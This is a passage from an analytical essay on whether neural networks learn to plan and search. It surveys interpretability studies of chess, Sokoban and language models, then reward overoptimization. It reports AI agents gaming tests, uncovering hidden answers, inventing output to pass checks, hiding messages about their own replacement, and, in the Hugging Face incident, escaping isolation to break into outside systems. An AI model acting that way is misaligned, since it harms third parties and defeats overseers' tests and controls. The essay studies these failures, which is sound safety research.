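
Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves in the same network. In some puzzles, the head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

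How well it works depends on the type of position. The effects were strongest when the opponent captured a piece the player had just moved, and weakest when the player captured a piece the opponent had just moved. These patterns were similar early and late in the sequence, which suggests that Leela reuses the same kind of mechanism for different future moves.

Cruz also tested alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two about equally good continuations, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to play A, as expected, since the probabilities have to add up to 100%. But patching the landing square of B's third move also often made Leela more likely to play A. The later part of one line therefore affects whether Leela chooses the other, as we would expect if Leela compares where the two lines lead. Cruz acknowledges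 that these experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its computation down into features, units that each respond to a particular pattern, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two highest-rated moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, an overlap of 7.05% when measured as shared features divided by all the features on either list. The overlap was 1.63% in positions where the network strongly favored one move and 8.39% where it was uncertain.

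Lin and colleagues also disabled features one at a time. Disabling a feature affected later features that supported the same move much more than those that supported the other move. Leela therefore seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel and compare them at the end.

Any policy network scores each legal move, so some comparison of first moves is built into the design. This comparison counts as search only if the scores depend on what would happen after each move. Cruz's experiment with B's third move tests whether they do for two rival lines, but covers only three moves of each.

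It is also unclear how general such abilities are. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses another chess transformer, which has 270 million parameters and plays at a rating of 2750 without a search program. Its strength drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The pieces still move as usual, so a general search procedure should mostly carry over. The drop suggests that the network depends heavily on familiar patterns, although a network that does search would also play badly if it evaluated unfamiliar positions inaccurately.

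### Winning moves that the network finds but doesn't play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move Leela would output if it stopped early, by passing the activations from each layer through the network's final output stage. They used the same network as Jenner and colleagues. In many puzzles that Leela fails, a middle layer ranks the correct move first, but later layers replace it with another move, sometimes even when the correct move is an immediate checkmate.

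Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela plays a quiet move instead of the correct one in 68.3%.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions, but its result doesn't determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead was failing and the middle layers were finding the right move by luck. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solves. Patching and cutting the connection in layer 12 also had similar effects to before, though somewhat smaller.

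Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the chess network Leela forgets some correct puzzle solutions because a learned preference for safe play, in the chess sense, overrides them. Its later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

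On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92%. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover moves that Leela had already found. It probably makes Leela play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on one network and don't have a detailed account of how it implements the preference for safety.

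Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network assigned that move a probability of 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they disabled a feature that detects White's own pawn near the king, the checkmating move's probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

Unlike the cauldron model, Leela doesn't always choose what it rates highest. It has one output for choosing moves and another that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the second output rates the correct move above the one Leela plays. A network can therefore find an aggressive move, rate the result highly and still play something safer. This supports critics who expect ordinary habits to restrain a planner, much as a small penalty on spills restrains the cauldron model.

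But more search at run time can overcome the restraint. Sandmann and colleagues put the network back into the full engine with its weights unchanged. Given enough time, the search program recovered the forgotten puzzles, although the last layer's preference slowed it down. A tester who saw only the network's own moves would underestimate which moves it can find.

Nobody trained Leela to hold back in these positions, either. Leela learns to imitate the results of a search, and Sandmann and colleagues calculated that in forgotten puzzles this search would put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The positions probably never came up in training, so Leela seems to apply a habit that works in most games to positions where the habit is wrong. A habit could likewise stop a planner from taking a harmful action that its developers never thought of, but the developers couldn't rely on that happening.

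### A planner in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player has to push each box onto a target in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so planning is useful because one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

The best-understood network for this game is a recurrent one, which carries activations from one step to the next and reuses the same weights. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. Arthur Guez and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2019, argued that it plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) recounts that showing the network the opening position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%. A network that only reacted to the current position would be unlikely to improve with extra time.

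Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. Thomas Bush and colleagues then used probes to find a representation of the plan that affects the network's moves. They suggested that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

The 2025 study explains much of how this works. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers with the same layout as the board. In 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. One channel might mark the squares where a box will go down, and another the squares where it will go right.

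Erasing what the path channels stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the path channels for boxes and for the player made the network take a different action in 88.1% of attempts.

The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks possible first steps next to the boxes and possible last steps next to the targets.
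2. It extends these paths repeatedly, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and usually turns only when it has to.
3. Where a path hits an obstacle, the network gives that square a negative number. This number spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another path can grow.
4. If two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

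Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step with a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that a trained network can develop rival plans and choose between them.

The researchers argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs slightly from its reward. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but the numbers in the path channels don't measure path length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

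Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an explicit objective. The network assigns strengths to parts of a path instead of scoring whole plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues list several ways these strengths differ from a normal value function. But the network's ability to build a route nobody showed it and choose it over another matters more to the worry about extreme actions.

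Its planner is somewhat general. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. It can also handle new arrangements of walls and targets. However, it plans only for getting boxes onto targets, and it can consider only steps and pushes.

### Rhymes that language models plan

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Some of its activations at the end of the first line already represented "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those activations, the model often ended the second line with "habit" instead and changed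 the words leading up to it. They could even make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

This is evidence of forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and this representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

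Three 2026 papers looked for the same abilities in open models. Maar and colleagues, who tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, reported the most positive results. They could change a model's rhyme by steering its activations at the end of the first line. To test backward planning, they took the second line alone, removed its last word and had the model fill it in. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the paper concludes that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

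Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their first, simple task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Disabling the features that represent the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, so the largest model seems to plan one word ahead.

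It did worse on couplets. Steering could give the larger models a new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words in between didn't lead up to it. A steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original wording as from the wording it produced under steering. The larger models mostly wrote until they were near the end of the line and then used the first line to work out the rhyme, rather than planning the whole line.

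*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why probes aren't enough. The paper covers Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But patching those activations had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%. Patching had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models rely on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line.

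On ordinary text, the researchers' probe predicted the token (a word or part of a word) eight positions ahead no better than guessing from how common each token is. Models therefore don't seem to represent words far ahead unless the task requires it.

These papers disagree partly about where to intervene. Maar and colleagues steer either the line break or the last word before it, whichever works better. Steering the last word changes the sound the model has to match, so it would also work on a model that looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming word. Their fill-in test is stronger evidence of planning, but the poem's subject may explain part of the result. A second line about nightfall could easily end in "light" even if the model never planned the rhyme.

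Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons why planning might be rare in these models. Planning is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce its loss. In ordinary language-model training, the text also supplies the correct previous words at each step, so a model that prepares badly for a later word doesn't have to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which may favor planning more strongly. The models in all these studies are smaller or older than today's leading ones, and they had to plan inside their activations, without writing out their reasoning first.

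### How strong is the evidence for each kind of search?

| Ability | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead along one line | Leela and the Sokoban network, rhymes in some language models | Strong in the two games, mixed in language models |
| Comparing plans | Rival routes in Sokoban, 609 puzzles with two good lines in chess | Good in Sokoban, suggestive in chess |
| Searching for a new goal | New target squares in Sokoban, steered rhymes | Weak |
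| Searching over real-world actions | None in these studies | None |

A planner that accepts new goals could, for example, plan to trap every box in a corner as easily as to put boxes on targets. None of these studies gave a game-playing network a new kind of goal and checked whether its planner could pursue it. The closest results come from language models, where researchers replaced the planned word with another and the model sometimes wrote a line leading up to the new word. That is a very small change of goal, and the experiments don't show that the model compared different ways to reach the new word.

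The games also limit which actions a planner can consider, so even a perfect search would find nothing like the flooded workplace. These networks show that training can produce parts of a planner, but not what a planner would do with a much wider choice of actions.

None of these studies appears to have measured the flatness of the network it examined, so they don't show whether planners occupy broad basins. The Sokoban results count against the idea that gradient descent can't reach a planner. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained from different random starting points, which would be very unlikely if training had to hit a tiny, isolated region by luck. But repeated success doesn't show that the basin is broad, because the loss surface could also slope toward a narrow one.

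## Do today's models find extreme actions by searching as they run?

The chess, Sokoban and rhyming networks had to do all their planning in their activations. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out its thinking before it answers, can also plan in writing. Many recent models can also run programs and see the results. Some have reached high scores in ways nobody intended, and in July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test. If the AIs found these actions by searching with fixed weights, the planner argument is about something that already happens, but these cases are much weaker evidence of search if training had rewarded the same actions until they became habits.

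### Search beyond a single pass

A model that writes out its steps gets around Vendrov's limit on computation. His example network can do five billion operations in one pass, half of what it needs to score a million plans. If it ran once for each of 16,000 written tokens, it could do 80 trillion operations, and scoring the plans would use about 0.01% of them.

Writing out plans is a slow way to search. If a model needs 40 tokens to describe and judge a plan, it can consider only 400 plans in 16,000 tokens. That may still be plenty, since Vendrov suggested that people consider only a few dozen.

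Operators can widen the search by drawing many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, which is the best-of-*N* method from the cauldron example. Each answer takes a full run of the network, and *N* can be as large as the operator will pay for.

Tools help in a different way, because an agent that can run code can use the result of each attempt to choose the next one. The cauldron model had to predict whether its helpers would work, whereas an agent with tools can build one and test it. Testing corrects some of the evaluator's wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct errors in how the evaluator judges whether an outcome is good.

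Models may or may not use the extra computation for search. A model can write thousands of tokens along a single line of thought, which is look-ahead at most, but the network may also make comparisons internally that the text leaves out.

### More samples from the same weights

Best-of-*N* sampling is the cleanest test of run-time search, because researchers can raise *N* without changing anything else. The evaluator is usually a reward model trained to imitate human ratings.

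Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an influential early version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels. Then they drew *N* answers from a language model, picked the one a proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score. As *N* grew, the gold score rose and then fell.

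They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-*N* it depends only on *N*, as long as no two answers tie:

divergence = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

To derive the formula, let *u* be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For ordinary answers, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *N* answers is *N* × *u*^(*N*−1) times as likely as an ordinary answer to land at *u*. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, log *N* + (*N* − 1) × log *u*, over the chosen answers. For these answers, log *u* averages −1/*N*, so the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

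With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For *N* = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 0.999, about 5.9 nats. For *N* = 60,000, it is about 10 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats.

Gao and Schulman's team found that a simple curve fitted the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, then

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the harm builds up. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape.

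| Samples | Divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 10 billion | 22.0 | 0.29 |

With these values, the score peaks at about 1,400 samples and then falls so slowly that blind sampling has to go very far past the peak before it undoes the benefit of searching. The last row is well beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested, but the curve they chose using data for up to 1,000 samples correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

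As the earlier calculations showed, independent errors that follow a bell curve wouldn't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The problem was smaller with larger proxies. Using a larger language model to write the answers made almost no difference to how much the gap between proxy and gold scores grew, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

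The recent paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, more search stops helping unless the proxy is also trained on more comparisons, and because of the logarithm, it needs many more.

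*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the rise and fall of true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but its theorem is weaker. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as search increases. It can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

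In one experiment, they altered a proxy so that it ranked the top-scoring answers in reverse order and was exactly right about the rest. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a more cautious selection method earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-*N* from around 50 samples. This small flaw matters because a longer search is more likely to select an affected answer. A single sample has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%, while the best of 10 has a 40% chance and the best of 50 has a 92% chance.

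The cautious method picks answer *i* with probability proportional to e^(λ × score of *i*), instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-*N*. Finding a good λ requires checking the true quality of at least a sample of answers.

The same problem affects tasks with definite right answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as *N* grew. When the researchers lowered each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it was to the evaluator, accuracy kept rising.

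*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends this from text to models that choose physical actions from images and instructions. As *N* grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing less greedily among 75 candidates helped only modestly. No single setting was best under every type of error for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations.

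These experiments show that more search can make outcomes worse while the weights stay the same. But the researchers supplied the search procedure and the evaluator, and the candidates were outputs the model might have produced anyway. An agent that looks for its own ways to score highly is closer to the planner in the argument.

### Agents that exploit their tasks

Researchers call it specification gaming when a model takes an action that scores well but that its developers or users didn't intend. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models tampered with a chess environment instead of playing well. Ordinary chess programs have the same goal of winning, but they can choose only legal moves, while these models had a wider choice of actions.

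*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this more broadly, with eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. A program checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program, identified this loose check, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

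Every leading model the researchers tested exploited most of the eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all three. The exploits are also mild, and the researchers deliberately made them easy.

A newer model shows how much this behaviour can distort a test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model sometimes tried to uncover hidden tests or a hidden answer.

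| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities, and it didn't publish the cheating rate. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

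### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far began on 8 July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an unreleased research model of about the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards.

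Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

They concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the test's automated scorer worked than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. So they kept looking for a way to fool a check that OpenAI hadn't implemented. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but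 joined it because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI describes the motive differently in its technical report on the incident, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and they give detailed reasons for their interpretation. But they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

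This is closer to the flooded workplace than anything in the earlier experiments. The agents had a narrow goal, a wide choice of actions and a mistaken idea of what would score well, and people who had nothing to do with the test suffered the consequences. But the agents divided up the work and built on each other's results, rather than acting as a single planner comparing complete plans. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

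### Did the agents find these actions or learn them?

Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish run-time discovery from a trained habit. Researchers can keep the weights fixed and vary how much the model searches. They can also check whether the exploit is new, since a model can't have practised something that never came up in training. Developers can check their training records to see whether similar actions earned rewards.

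Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much six models reasoned. All six exploited their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. But in at least one setting, more reasoning made each model exploit less. The two Claude models, for instance, recorded invalid sales less often when they reasoned more. Their overall exploitation rates were highest, or tied for highest, when they didn't reason at all, which suggests that some exploits are quick responses that reasoning can correct.

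Even a clear rise in cheating with longer runs wouldn't prove search. Suppose a model cheats purely out of habit, with a 1% chance of doing so in every 1,000 tokens it writes. It would cheat in about 2.5% of runs of 2,480 tokens and 15% of runs of 16,000 tokens, the low and high limits for some of the models in the study. That is a sixfold rise without any comparison of plans. A better test would also change whether the exploit raises the score. If it stopped working and the model could tell, a planner should drop it, while a simple habit would persist.

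The study has something like this in its email setting, where an assistant decides which messages its user should read. In one version, a colleague recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, and in the other, the email assistant itself. The researchers count only how much more often the model hides the second message than the first. A difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on what it stands to lose, although training could also instil a habit this specific.

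*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning, because it compares answers with and without reasoning from the same model on the same prompts. In partly misaligned Llama and Falcon models, reasoning increased the activity associated with reward hacking (gaming a score). In Qwen models, the effect was weaker or reversed. These results are measurements of activations, so they don't show that the models cheated more.

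The best evidence of discovery during a run comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), in which models play a series of text games that contain exploits and can remember earlier games. Models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found an exploit. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A habit with a constant chance of appearing in each game could explain the delay, but it wouldn't become near-certain after its first appearance. Since the weights don't change between games, the model must be using something it learned during the run.

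The evidence that training matters is equally good. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model's exploit rate was between 32% and 170% higher. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. Developers had trained these models heavily on coding tasks, so we would expect this pattern if training had rewarded similar exploits. But the researchers say they can't tell how much of the increase comes from such rewards and how much from the general style of reasoning that this training produces.

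*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also points to both influences. Agents with tools generally exploited tasks more often when they had more steps, with a sharp jump at five steps. The rise was much steeper in models whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning. Models with broader training in helpfulness and safety had rates near zero, so longer tasks don't lead every model to cheat.

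Only OpenAI has published much about training records. When it reviewed the training runs behind the models in the Hugging Face incident, it found that cheating had increased as training went on. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent found an unintended way to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

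Some of what happened in July was therefore not new to the main research model. Agents had already improvised ways to communicate during training in May, and OpenAI thinks this made the idea more likely to occur to them again. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases rose sharply. No outsider has confirmed these findings, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

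Other details favour discovery at run time. The agents used previously unknown flaws, so they can't have simply copied a method from their training text. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the unauthorised communication when they used more reasoning and when their tasks were harder. In its own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents seem to have tried other approaches mostly when the intended one failed, though long, unsuccessful runs also gave them more time to stumble on those approaches.

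I think these findings fit together if training taught a general tendency and run-time search supplied the particular action. Rewarding an agent whenever it gets around an obstacle could teach it to look for unintended routes when it is stuck. Which route it finds depends on which ones exist, how long it can look and what other agents have already found. Developers can remove known exploits from training, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of those it has seen. But a model with this tendency could still find new ones.

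The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is more limited. Exploits that depend on a task's details suggest some discovery during the run, but METR didn't publish a comparison of search budgets or any training records. There are no such records for the models in the chess study either. A fuller test would compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, give both versions several search budgets, and use exploits researchers devised after training ended. None of these studies does all three.

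Ordinary instructions can also restrain a model without changing its weights. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's public products. This gives critics some support, because a model may rarely take an extreme action even if its search can reach it. It also means that a test under one set of instructions may reveal little about how the same model behaves under another.

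The evidence in these cases concerns behaviour, so it doesn't show that any model's weights lie in a broad basin. But the best-of-*N* results don't depend on whether they do. The weights and their basin are the same whether an operator draws one sample or 60,000, so the shape of the basin can't explain why the chosen answers get worse as more samples are drawn.

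## Would the extremes a learned planner finds be dangerous or merely useless?

Even if a network contains a planner that carries out whichever plan its evaluator scores highest, Belrose and Pope expect no catastrophe, because they think that plan would usually be useless. An evaluator that learned from examples gives its most extreme scores to odd inputs that exaggerate a few features of those examples. A long search would find plans that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, and few of those would accomplish anything in the real world.

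### The hospital planner

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a system that plans a hospital's operations. The system generates *N* possible plans with a language model, uses a trained classifier to estimate the odds that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. It therefore searches explicitly for plans that do well on an objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

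Belrose and Pope expect that if *N* became arbitrarily large, the system would choose something like telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't think it would start avoiding lawsuits in flexible, creative or dangerous ways, such as hacking the server it runs on or blackmailing the hospital's administrator into cancelling all future surgery. The classifier learned from historical plans, in which cleaning and checking were presumably associated with fewer lawsuits, so replacing a step about blackmail with one more step about cleaning would improve the plan's score.

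Their argument has four premises:

1. The classifier can only choose among plans that the language model proposes.
2. It has learned simple features that separated risky plans from safe ones in the past, and its most extreme estimates go to plans that exaggerate those features.
3. Pointless plans can exaggerate the features more than plans for seizing power can.
4. An evaluator that arises inside a network during training would resemble the classifier in these respects.

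A useless plan can still do harm. If the hospital followed the cleaning plan, patients would die waiting for surgery, but the staff would notice within hours and stop. A competent harmful plan would account for their reaction.

### What can the language model propose?

Belrose and Pope say the inner objective acts more like a Bayesian update on the language model's prior than like the system's true goal, shifting the odds among plans the model already tends to produce. Best-of-*N* selection can make a plan at most *N* times as likely as it was among the model's own proposals, however well it scores. If the model proposes breaking into the server once in a billion plans, a search through 10,000 plans will choose the break-in at most once in 100,000 searches.

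This protects a system that searches a modest number of plans, but not one like Belrose and Pope describe, where *N* is arbitrarily large. The break-in would almost certainly appear among ten billion plans (the chance of its being absent is about 1 in 22,000), and the classifier would then have to reject it.

A planner that refines its candidates step by step could also reach rare plans with far fewer attempts. Reinforcement learning can make an unusual kind of plan common by rewarding it, as seems to have happened before the Hugging Face incident.

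Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a real inner optimizer is very unlikely to draw plans at random in a single step. They still expect the same basic dynamics, because any such system must use scores to select among its internal computations. If the method of selection adds biases, they argue, the system's behaviour will match the inner objective even less. That may be right, but the departure from the inner objective could be in a good or a bad direction.

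### Descriptions and consequences

The hospital classifier scores descriptions of plans. A different evaluator might use a world model (an internal model of how the world responds to actions) to predict each plan's outcome and score the predicted outcome.

To compare them, suppose every plan has 50 steps, and the classifier starts at log odds of −2 for a lawsuit and subtracts 0.2 for each step that involves cleaning or checking. The last column gives invented figures for what an accurate world model might predict.

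| Plan | Cleaning or checking steps | Classifier's estimate of a lawsuit | World model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate normally | 10 | 1.8% | 2% |
| Clean constantly and never operate | 50 | 0.0006% | 30% |
| Break into the server, clean the rest of the time | 40 | 0.005% | 30% |
| Operate, then falsify the records of any mistakes | 10 | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The classifier ranks constant cleaning first, as Belrose and Pope say it would. The plan that breaks into the server comes second because it uses ten steps that could have gone to cleaning. Falsifying records adds nothing to the fourth plan's score because no such step appeared in the classifier's training data.

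The planner would reject constant cleaning because its world model would predict lawsuits from the families of untreated patients. It would choose the plan to falsify records instead. That plan is extreme in the sense relevant to edge instantiation, because it does very well on the stated goal by sacrificing something the goal left out. It is also competent, and harder to notice than constant cleaning.

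The break-in is unlikely under either evaluator, but for different reasons. If the evaluator is a world model that predicts lawsuits, a plan doesn't score higher by changing the model's output, because a false score on a server doesn't stop anyone suing. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, has described this point using earlier work by Daniel Dewey. An agent that tries to maximise the reward coming out of a box gains by tampering with the box. If the agent instead uses the box's present contents to judge possible futures, tampering doesn't make a future score higher.

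Real evaluators probably fall somewhere between these two. A classifier built from a large language model was trained on a great deal of text about what happens to hospitals that stop operating, so it might give the cleaning plan a lower score even though its only input is a description.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A plan's score can exceed its true value because the evaluator expects the wrong outcome or because it values the outcome wrongly:

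score − true value = (score − evaluator's score for the actual outcome) + (evaluator's score for the actual outcome − true value)

The first difference is prediction error and the second is valuation error. In the cauldron example, with w₁ = 100, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 0, the plan to use helpers scored 96.99. If the helpers break down before they move any water, the cauldron stays empty. The evaluator would score that outcome at −3 for the wasted effort, which is also its true value, so the gap of 99.99 is all prediction error. If the helpers work, the prediction is almost exactly right, and the gap comes from the 200 points of damage that the evaluator doesn't count.

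A search for the highest score favours both prediction errors and valuation errors. A plan that wins because the planner mispredicted its outcome will probably fail, but one that wins because the planner overvalued its outcome will work and do something people don't like.

Greater capability and testing with tools reduce prediction error but not valuation error. As models improve, the extremes they find should therefore become less like constant cleaning and more like falsified records. This is the best reply that defenders of the planner argument have to the hospital example.

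The reply assumes that predictions stay accurate for strange plans, where a model has had the least training. In a discussion of Turner's work on evaluators, a participant on the critics' side argued that an agent may be able to fool an evaluator that exists only in its own head, but that this has no obvious connection to acting dangerously. Turner answered that open-ended tasks do make evaluators easier to fool, because more can happen and the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps and 10⁴⁰ plans of 40 steps. It would be surprising if an evaluator judged all of them sensibly. But this supports Belrose and Pope as much as anyone who fears a catastrophe, since most inputs that fool an evaluator may be nonsense.

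### Would an evaluator inside a network be any different?

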